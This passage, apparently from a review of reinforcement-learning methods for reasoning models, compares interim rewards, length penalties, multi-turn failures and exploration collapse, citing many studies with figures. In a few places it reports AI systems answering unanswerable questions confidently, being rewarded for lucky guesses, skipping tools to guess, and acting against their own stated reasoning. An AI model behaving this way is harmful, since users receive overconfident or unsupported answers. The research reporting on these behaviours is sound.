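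They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on 40,315 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning and four short answers at every cut. They compared their method with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method that samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO normally rewards only the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, first with the full 8,000-token budget and then averaged over 32 budgets up to that length.

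| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, last cut only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, weights proportional to length | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

All three versions beat GRPO on both measures. Weighting all cuts equally instead of rewarding only the last one raised average accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered final accuracy by 0.2, a drop that may be due to chance. So rewarding early answers did little or no harm to final accuracy, but it was not the main reason for the improvement over GRPO.

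The last-cut version still used interim answers to train the model to answer well from unfinished reasoning and to judge each stretch of reasoning against the scores the chain had already reached. Both uses helped in separate tests.

The results of another test were more favorable to interim rewards. Qi and colleagues changed only the reward for reasoning in GRPO's training, giving more weight to later cuts. Accuracy rose at full length and on average over the four cuts, and the model's reasoning became shorter. Two length penalties also shortened the reasoning, but they reduced accuracy and made training unstable. On a model with about 7 billion parameters, the full method improved accuracy under interruption by up to 5 points. Its final accuracy was above GRPO's for most of the training but varied widely.

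### Why interim scoring helped here

AnytimeReasoner collects interim answers on side branches. The model writes its whole chain of reasoning, and the training program then cuts copies of the chain short and prompts the model to answer from each one. Giving an interim answer doesn't use up a turn the model could spend reasoning, and the model never sees that answer as it reasons further. The experiment therefore resembles the first of the four cases, where a free lookup always keeps some value, rather than the second, where it can become a loss.

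Interim scores also improve *credit assignment*, which means working out which actions led to success. With a single reward at the end, training gives every token in a successful chain the same credit. Suppose a chain with interim scores gives wrong answers at the first two cuts and right ones at the last two. With equal weights, the reward still to come is 0.5 for tokens written before the 6,000 mark and 0.25 for those written after it. Training then gives more credit to the reasoning that led to the answer than to what the model wrote afterwards.

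Finally, the problems were self-contained, so the model needed no document, search or reply from a user. It also faced no penalty for thinking longer. The results are good evidence that a model can benefit from interim scoring while it works something out, but they don't show how such scoring would affect an agent that had to gather evidence.

Qi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for their objective. With ideal extraction of answers, more reasoning can't reduce accuracy, so the weighted score can't exceed the final score. Raising the weighted score therefore raises a lower bound on the final score. But even when this bound holds for two policies, the one with the higher weighted score can still have the worse final score. In the second case above, with w = 0.5, looking first earns 0.45 on the weighted score and 0.9 on the final answer, while answering twice earns 0.6 on both.

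Real models also fall short of ideal extraction. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) stopped five reasoning models at random points and sampled eight answers at each point. As reasoning continued, accuracy sometimes fell by more than random variation between answers would explain.

### Rewards for progress

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), which rewards the change in a model's chance of success. The researchers developed it after examining a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They divided its working into episodes, separated by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and forced an answer after each one. When the model used more than 40 episodes, its accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Taking a majority vote after fewer episodes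 often worked better. An outcome reward doesn't discourage the extra episodes, because it gives direct and wandering solutions the same reward if both succeed.

MRT defines an episode's progress as the chance of a right answer if the model stops after the episode, minus the chance if it stops before. Training adds this difference, times a constant α, to the outcome reward. In the running example, the lookup's progress is 0.3, so its total value rises to 0.3(1 + α). Information-gain rewards for lookups use a similar idea.

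MRT does not reproduce the exact cancellation of the fourth case, because it takes the earlier episodes from a previous version of the model and rewards only the progress made in the next episode. Qi and colleagues call this greedy. For instance, a search that reveals only where to search next would earn no progress reward, although it could still contribute to the outcome reward.

Qu and colleagues started from two small models already trained to reason. The first, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, averaged 54.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO raised this to 55.0% and MRT to 55.9%, while a length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. On AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition, the length penalty cut accuracy from 36.7% to 30.3%. The second model's average rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with GRPO and 47.1% with MRT. MRT also shortened the reasoning slightly.

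AnytimeReasoner reached 32.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.3% for MRT from the same starting model. But Qi and colleagues trained AnytimeReasoner on about ten times as many problems and tested it with half as many tokens, so the scores don't show that its reward is better.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adds a curriculum to the AnytimeReasoner approach. The curriculum gives the model less room to reason on kinds of problem it has mastered and more on those it still gets wrong. At each cut, the reward is the current score plus 0.3 times the change since the previous cut. An answer that stays right earns 1, one that turns from wrong to right earns 1.3, and one that turns from right to wrong earns −0.3.

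Over the whole chain, most of those changes cancel. With four cuts, the average reward is

(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + 1.3r₄) / 4.

The last answer's share of the weight rises from 25% to about 30%, and each of the others falls to about 23%. The penalty helps identify the step that turned a right answer wrong during training, but the overall incentive is close to that of AnytimeReasoner with equal weights. The change term also doesn't discourage padding, because it is zero when further reasoning leaves the answer unchanged.

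With 1,024 tokens, the combined method scored 61.5% on a set of competition problems, against 58.2% for AnytimeReasoner. How much the progress reward contributed is unclear, because Rahman and colleagues report that removing it lowers accuracy by 0.3 points in one comparison and by 1.2 points elsewhere.

### When rewards for brevity cut useful doubt

Length penalties reward a model for stopping sooner, even if more reasoning would improve its answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives a simple test for whether a model should stop, which compares its chance of being right if it stops now with its chance of being right if it continues. In the paper's running example these are 60% and 90%, so the model should continue.

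A typical length penalty changes that comparison. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes one in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1 minus a small amount for each token. If the lookup adds d to the deduction, the agent expects 0.9(1 − d) from looking, so it should answer without looking if d exceeds one-third. One penalty tested against AnytimeReasoner deducted at most 0.2. The lookup would still be worthwhile under that penalty, but an equally long stretch of reasoning that raised the chance of success from 60% to 70% might not be, since 0.7 × 0.8 is 0.56, less than the 0.6 expected from answering immediately. *Think Dense, Not Long* attributes part of the frequent loss of accuracy to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem.

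Methods that adapt to the problem do better. *ExpThink* (2026) tightens a problem's length target each time the model finds a shorter correct solution. It cut average length by up to 77% and improved accuracy at every model size tested. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) pushes for shorter reasoning only on problems the model already solves reliably. This worked better than a general length penalty, while hard limits on length failed badly. Much of the text these methods removed must therefore have added little to accuracy.

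However, accuracy on solvable problems can hide a loss of honest doubt. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that the accompanying passage did not answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised this 51% of the time. Two versions trained with L1, which rewards a model for keeping to a length target, did so only 35% and 37% of the time. One of them scored slightly higher than the original on a multilingual knowledge test, so checking accuracy alone might have missed this decline.

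The effect was much weaker in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the rate fell from 60% to 56–58%, and for Qwen3-8B it went from 76% to 76–79%. Telling the smallest model to be concise lowered its rate only to 49%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on how developers shorten the reasoning and is not inevitable.

Some training methods directly discourage models from checking their work. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes reflection, adjusting the penalty to each problem's complexity, because it found that wrong solutions contained too much reflection. But models can also start checking less without such a penalty. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO markedly reduced self-correction phrases on AIME 2025 problems, while a reward based on the model's confidence largely preserved them.

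Researchers disagree about how much such phrases matter. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned from 800 of their own correct solutions, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80% to 43% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 17% to 3% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and the models corrected themselves less often. The experiment used imitation training rather than a length reward, but it suggests that expressing doubt can help a model reason.

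By contrast, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of reasoning from 15 models and found that statements of uncertainty were often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the strongest signs of a right answer. Both findings could hold if models express more doubt on hard problems, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. Counting expressions of doubt is therefore a poor way to judge a length reward.

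A model can also reach a right answer with too little reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that when models stopped early, some of their correct answers had weaker supporting arguments. They also describe S-GRPO, a training method that rewards a correct answer more the earlier the model stops. A lucky guess then gets a larger reward than the same answer given after a check.

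## What an early answer does to the rest of the task

AnytimeReasoner took its interim answers from copies of the reasoning, so the model never read them. In an ordinary conversation, a model's answer stays in its context, the text it reads before writing each reply. The model then uses a premature answer and the assumptions behind it as material for the next one.

Suppose the agent in the running example says A, then makes the lookup and finds evidence for B. It should switch, but having already said A, it keeps that answer with probability s. The lookup's whole value of 0.3 comes from such switches, so it falls to 0.3(1 − s). If s is 1/3, the agent gains only 0.2 from looking. Giving the first answer a third of the marks causes the same loss, but here only the final answer counts.

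### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how models perform when the details of a task arrive over several messages. It takes complete instructions from existing benchmarks and splits each into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the goal, and each later one adds a detail.

In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions the opponent, the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give 3 hours. The right answer is 5, because melting cuts Jay's net gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

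GPT-4o drafted the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The tested model wasn't told that more details would follow, and it could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation ended at the first correct attempt or when the shards ran out. Wrong attempts carried no penalty, so an early attempt gave the model an extra chance to be correct.

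The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instructions were split. They summarise the fall as from about 90% with complete instructions to 65% with split ones, though the average proportional loss across models and tasks was larger, at 39%.

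Splitting the instructions did not make them much harder to understand. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score. In a smaller test with two models, performance dropped even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

Performance suffered mostly because the models became less consistent. The researchers ran every conversation ten times. The score at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so the same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next. With the randomness in the models' writing set to its minimum, the gap was still about 30 points for GPT-4o.

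Translation was an exception. Two models translated a ten-sentence document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither lost accuracy. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas the melting rate changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. As with the lookup, whether answering early hurts accuracy depends on whether later information should change the answer.

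### Early attempts and longer answers

Laban and colleagues suspected that early attempts fill a conversation with wrong assumptions, so they grouped the code and maths conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and it rose with each later fifth, to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. All 15 models scored higher in the last fifth than in the first, though three scored lower in the last than in the fourth. On the other four tasks, the models usually answered on the first turn, which left too little variation to study.

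Answers also grew longer with each attempt. By the end of a conversation, they were 20–300% longer than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668. The requirements were the same, so the extra code may be left over from earlier drafts.

The timing figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the models chose when to answer. Misunderstanding a problem may cause a model both to answer early and to fail. The figures also pool code with maths, and 11 of the 15 models scored lower on code than on maths when the instructions came in pieces. If they also attempted code sooner, some of the trend reflects the difference between the tasks.

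The rule for ending conversations may exaggerate the trend further. Suppose a model makes a wrong first attempt on turn 3 of two conversations. One stops on turn 5, when the model finds the right answer, and the other runs to turn 8 without one. As a share of the turns taken, the first attempt comes 60% of the way through the successful conversation and 38% of the way through the failed one. A correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth, because it ends the conversation.

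Random assignment would remove these problems. Researchers could make a model answer on the first turn in half of its conversations, prevent it from doing so in the other half, and compare its final answers on the same tasks. Laban and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they and others did change what the model read before its final answer.

### Restating the task and removing earlier replies

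Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. In one, each message repeated all the earlier shards. In the other, the user restated everything in a final message, and the model got one more attempt. The table gives average scores on the four tasks that were marked right or wrong.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
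| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, earlier shards repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contains everything in the second row, so the model doesn't have to recall or combine anything from earlier messages. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than it does without the preceding conversation, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, so something in that conversation must be lowering the scores. It could be the model's own answers, but it could also be the user's scattered messages.

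Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the two. They first repeated the basic comparison on all six tasks with five models. The two newest, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still lost 13.7 and 16.4 percentage points, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o.

The researchers then replaced every earlier model reply in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and kept the user's messages. When the same models wrote their final answers again, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss. Neutral text of the same length as the original replies worked equally well in a smaller sample, so the benefit came from removing the replies' content, not from shortening the conversation.

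The average change was small, but some scores rose a lot and others fell a lot. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls and fell by 13 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. On tasks marked right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would have changed anyway, since a model can answer the same conversation differently on a second try.

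Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six chances to improve, and when the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest effects twice more, only 43 had the same direction every time.

These experiments also removed replies that weren't early answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes a similar test in which the model could draw on retrieved documents. In that test, 44% of the replies attempted an answer and 41% asked for clarification. Removing a clarifying question can make the user's next message harder to understand, which would hide some of the benefit of removing a bad answer.

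*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the model's earlier replies restored part of the accuracy lost on the split maths problems. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had originally reached the wrong answer because of a detail it invented early on.

In one real chat, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. With the earlier reply removed, it wrote correct code. A second model, acting as judge, found such carried-over errors or habits in 14% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. But removing all earlier replies modestly lowered quality across the real chats studied. Some follow-up requests make no sense without the answer they refer to.

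### The intent-mismatch explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the model can do the task but misjudges what the user wants. People speak in fragments, and a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would mean. The simulated user in Laban's test never objects to a wrong assumption and just adds the next detail, so the model may treat the lack of objection as approval.

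They express this as a sum over the user's possible intentions, I:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | I) × P(I | conversation).

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clearly stated task, which is high, judging by its scores on complete instructions. The second is its ability to work out the user's intention, and Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to this second factor. They argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conversation doesn't contain the missing details.

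That argument applies to the early turns. By the last turn of Laban's test, the user has supplied every detail, and models that receive the same details in one message do well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts it needs. At that point, it has trouble putting them together, which a better model might learn to do.

One proposed remedy adds a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the original model to answer. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived from five examples per task. Each example pairs a failed conversation with the complete instruction.

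On the four tasks where answers were marked right or wrong, GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. The mediator raised the latter score to 72.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%, and the mediator raised its score to 81.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, compared with 54.7% for a plain summary of the conversation and 56.5% for a system that stores facts about the user.

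The improvement is large, but it fits both explanations. One of the mediator's rules was to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. The answering model therefore received a request that was clearer and also left out its own earlier answers.

A rough comparison with Li and colleagues' results helps separate the effect of scattered requirements from that of earlier replies. Rewriting the request raised code scores by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model, while blanking the earlier replies lowered them, so scattered requirements seem to be the bigger problem for code. Tool calls improved more than any other task under both treatments, so earlier replies probably do more harm there. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models, apart from related versions of DeepSeek.

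The simulated user may also account for some failures. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that the simulated user sometimes changed a constraint or left out a detail when rephrasing a shard. The study dropped 9 of 73 maths, code and database problems because the user's messages together did not convey the original question. Laban and colleagues had inspected 200 conversations and concluded that simulation errors hurt the model's performance in fewer than 2% of them.

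### When agents settle on a course

An agent that searches for evidence can also commit early without stating an answer, by settling on a line of inquiry. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this inside an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for facts and combine them. After each step, they recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes.

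When the internal states at the fourth step were similar across runs, the runs also tended to take a similar number of steps. The correlation between similarity and variation in the number of steps was −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would mean no relationship. Two other models showed the same pattern. On a second set of questions, the correlation for Llama was −0.83.

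Much of this has a simple explanation, which Mehta and Datta tested themselves. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar internal states and probably proceed in similar ways. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted variation in length better than the internal states did (correlation −0.63). Once the researchers accounted for that overlap, the internal states did not detectably improve the prediction. The original correlation was also close to zero on the harder half of the questions.

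The agent's states were also about as similar on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right, so similarity did not indicate that it was wrong. The measure detects stable behaviour, and an agent may be stable because it has found the right evidence. Mehta and Datta say the measure cannot show that an agent settled too soon.

In their final experiment, they did assign commitment, by telling the agent at the third step to commit to a strategy. They compared this instruction with neutral text of the same length and with no added text. The number of steps varied 28% less with the instruction than with the neutral text. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither. Telling this agent to commit therefore did little visible harm, but there was little room for harm because, in the original runs, the agent had answered 87 of the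 100 questions either correctly every time or wrongly every time.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed single decisions more closely. They placed gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model, in a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and measured which of the four possible moves the model preferred at each point.

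Across 1,276 decisions, the model settled on its preferred move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. It settled gradually, and by then had changed its preference about six times on average. When it also stated its choice in writing, its preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier.

Settling on a move halfway through its reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the model committed too early. It could see the whole maze, so it had nothing left to look up, and it may have spent the rest of its reasoning checking the move. But in three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

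The same study gives direct evidence that text in the context can steer a decision. The researchers added one sentence to the unfinished reasoning, stating that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, the sentence changed its preference every time. When the probability was 95% or above, the sentence changed it in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in under 10% of cases. An early answer that the model wrote itself could have a similar effect, although the added sentence was a blunt assertion and the model had no new evidence to weigh against it.

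### Whether rewards cause early answers

These studies show that models often answer or settle early, and they measure some of the harm this does. But none of them varied the reward used to train the model, so they do not show that rewards caused the behaviour. The marking in Laban's test cannot have caused it, since the models did not train on that test and were not told how the marking worked.

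Liu and colleagues suggest that early guesses are a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. This agrees with the incentive argument about right-or-wrong marking, but they did not test their explanation by training a model under a different reward. Early guessing may instead come from training on example conversations in which the user's first message usually contains everything needed. Kirichenko and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why the Tülu 3 models abstained less after training on examples.

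Li and colleagues cite later work that reduced the loss through reinforcement learning, and developers can also train models to ask questions. Rewards can therefore change how a model handles incomplete instructions. But these results don't establish why the model answered too early, because a new reward can correct a habit the model picked up from its training text.

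## How training can stop an agent from trying to find out

Reinforcement learning can remove good habits that a model picked up from its training text, as well as correct bad ones. An agent that sometimes looks things up at the start of training may stop doing so, even if the reward depends only on the final answer and looking things up would eventually earn more reward. This can happen because a lookup helps little until the agent has learned to use the result.

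In the running example, looking first earns 0.9 if the agent reads the result correctly, while answering at once earns 0.6. An untrained agent that looks first but can't understand the result, and so picks between A and B at random, earns only 0.5. At the start of training, answering at once therefore earns 0.1 more than looking first.

### Why looking fades before the skill forms

Let the agent look with probability p and answer at once with probability 1 − p. A language model sets such probabilities with a softmax function, which converts a score for each action into a probability. With two actions, only the difference z between their scores matters:

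p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If looking earns r_L on average and answering earns r_A, the expected reward is J = p·r_L + (1 − p)·r_A. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r_L − r_A).

Training moves z in the direction that raises J. At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025, so training makes the agent look less often. Practice would eventually raise the difference in brackets from −0.1 to +0.3, but the agent practises only when it looks. If it needs 1,000 lookups before looking earns 0.6, the same as not looking, that takes 2,000 attempts at p = 0.5 and 50,000 at p = 0.02.

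The factor p(1 − p) also shrinks the gradient as looking becomes rare. Even if the agent acquired the full skill at p = 0.02, the gradient would be only 0.006, compared with 0.075 at p = 0.5. With exact gradients the policy would still recover eventually, but real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, and a rare action may not appear in them.

GRPO, for example, scores each attempt only relative to its group's average. If the agent looks something up with probability p = 0.02, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes no lookup is 0.98⁸, or 85%. Every attempt in such a group starts by answering at once. The scores relative to the average add up to zero, so their effects on that choice cancel, and the agent learns nothing about looking. Another 14% of groups contain exactly one lookup, which may succeed or fail by luck. The policy has stopped trying an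 action and can no longer learn its worth, which is called *exploration collapse*.

### Entropy and accuracy

Researchers usually track exploration through *policy entropy*, which measures how uncertain the policy's next choice is:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of choosing a. Entropy is zero when the policy always makes the same choice. For the choice between looking and answering, it is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.02. For language models, researchers normally average it over every token the model writes.

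Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models on maths and coding problems. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. Accuracy R closely followed the curve

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy e^H equals 1, so the curve gives a ceiling of b − a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

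Their explanation is that training mostly reinforces actions that are already likely, which makes the policy more certain. Entropy, which measures the policy's uncertainty, falls when an action's log-probability and its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the average) have a positive covariance. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. Reinforcing a rare action makes the policy less certain. In the running example, reinforcing a skilled lookup (p = 0.02) would raise entropy, but the agent hardly ever makes one.

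A small share of tokens had covariances far above the average, so Cui and colleagues restricted those. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a few of them out of each update, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes in their probabilities. They compared both with clip-higher, which loosens a common limit on updates. Under the usual limit, training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in a round, and clip-higher raises this to 28%. A proportional limit is tight for rare tokens, since a 20% rise takes a probability of 0.02 only to 0.024. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths tests.

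| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Clip-higher helped early in training but later became unstable. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that it works by preserving updates that raise entropy, which only partly offsets entropy's overall decline. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

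### Variety in wording, solutions and evidence-seeking

Cui and colleagues acknowledged that their curve may not be universal, because other models and training data had produced different entropy patterns. A more basic problem, raised in work from 2026, is that token entropy can miss the kind of exploration that matters.

Suppose an attempt contains 200 tokens, and one of them determines whether the agent looks something up. If the probability of a lookup falls from 0.5 to 0.02, entropy at that token falls by about 0.6 nats, but the average over the attempt falls by only 0.003. An agent could lose nearly all its lookups with almost no change in average entropy, the usual measure.

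Variety in wording can rise while variety in solutions falls. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a numerical case in which entropy over solution strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 as token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. The paper applies the entropy curve to strategies instead of tokens and replaces e^H with e^(H/κ), where κ varies from case to case and κ = 1 gives Cui and colleagues' formula. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) adds that a model can keep token entropy high by choosing at random among plausible words that lead to invalid reasoning.

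*BODHI* (2026) measured variety in solutions more directly, by sampling 128 continuations from each of 200 partly finished pieces of reasoning and grouping them by meaning. Models trained with reinforcement learning produced less variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues from theory that concentrating on a few strategies eventually makes accuracy fall, which is worse than the plateau in Cui and colleagues' formula.

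A model can produce many different arguments for A without opening a document, so varied solutions don't guarantee that it searches for evidence. Detecting whether it has stopped searching requires counting its lookups and testing whether they help.

Low entropy may also be a warning sign that a model is losing honest doubt. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, though this association doesn't show that one caused the other.

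### Agents that stopped using their tools

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, directly observed an agent looking things up less after training. The agent answered questions about the positions of objects in photographs and could zoom in on part of an image before answering. It had already learned to use this tool and at first did so in about 20% of attempts, but after 80 steps of ordinary training it did so in about 2%. A penalty for length doesn't explain the fall, because the researchers excluded attempts that ran too long instead of counting them as failures.

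Accuracy nevertheless rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. To find out whether the tool mattered, the researchers trained other versions of the agent.

| Training | Accuracy | Attempts using the tool at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 59.9% | 100% |
| Entropy bonus | 62.9% | 3% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 57.8% | 0% |

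Losing the tool did little harm here, since using it in every attempt added only 0.7 points. The entropy bonus seems to have helped by making the agent explore more widely while it still used the tool, since the agent zoomed in on more varied parts of each image and the bonus gave no benefit when the tool was banned. The true gap may be smaller than the scores suggest, because 62.9% is the best score during that run, whereas 59.2% is where ordinary training levelled off. The three versions that could use tools ranked in the same order on medical images, with scores of 46.3%, 47.2% and 48.8%.

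*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for accuracy often skipped its tools and guessed from the original image. In another training setting, the model used the tools but often answered first, so the tool calls could not have informed its answer.

Training can also increase searching. In *VerlTool* (2025), which describes a system for training agents with tools, database calls fell as the model memorised the results it could expect, but web searches rose sharply because their results were too long and varied to memorise. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model that had first been trained on demonstrations went from less than one working tool call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy on an arithmetic game improved.

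If an untrained agent already earns 0.65 from looking, r_L − r_A is +0.05, so the gradient increases the probability of looking from the start, even when only the final answer is rewarded and there is no bonus for looking. The risk that training will stop an agent from looking is greatest when a lookup is hard to use well and a guess is often right.

### Collapse in tasks with several turns

Training can also go wrong on tasks with many steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models on tasks such as pushing boxes around a grid and crossing a slippery frozen lake. The models often improved at first and then collapsed into repetitive reasoning, which the researchers call the Echo Trap. In one frozen-lake run, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped sharply at training step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90.

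That spread matters because group-relative training learns from differences between attempts. When the researchers kept only the 75% of starting positions with the most varied rewards, frozen-lake training stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and keeping only half prevented the collapse.

The models' written reasoning on the box-pushing task also got shorter, from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Models trained without written reasoning did about as well on this task, so the shortening may not have been a loss. On a shopping task, where the starting model was already fairly good, training succeeded without collapse.

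A follow-up study, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), found a failure that entropy doesn't reveal, which it calls template collapse. The model writes varied reasoning that hardly depends on the problem. The study measured *mutual information*, which here means how well one can tell from the reasoning which problem prompted it. Across training runs, mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy ranged from −0.11 to −0.14.

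The researchers attribute the failure to groups in which all attempts earn similar rewards. Such groups give little information about the task, but entropy bonuses and similar terms still change the model at full strength. To test this, they sorted problems by how widely their rewards varied and trained separate models on each quarter. Success fell steadily from the quarter with the most varied rewards to the quarter with the least.

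Filtering out low-spread problems raised the average peak score on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO, an older training method that uses a separate model to estimate expected reward. With GRPO, it rose from 67.5% to 71.2%, although the frozen-lake score fell by 3 points. The benefit disappeared when the lake was so slippery that rewards varied mostly by chance.

Training can also collapse for reasons other than lost exploration. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on tasks requiring several tool calls. GRPO lowered its score from 3.5% to 0%. The model began to misuse the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn, until its replies contained almost nothing but those markers. On a second benchmark with a different format for tool calls, the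 trained model scored 24.8%, close to the original model's 26.0%. It could still use tools, but training had ruined its ability to call them in the first format.

### Keeping lookups alive until they pay

Given this gradient, a direct remedy would be to teach the agent to use a lookup before reinforcement learning begins. If demonstrations raise the initial reward for looking from 0.5 to above 0.6, training will favour looking from the start.

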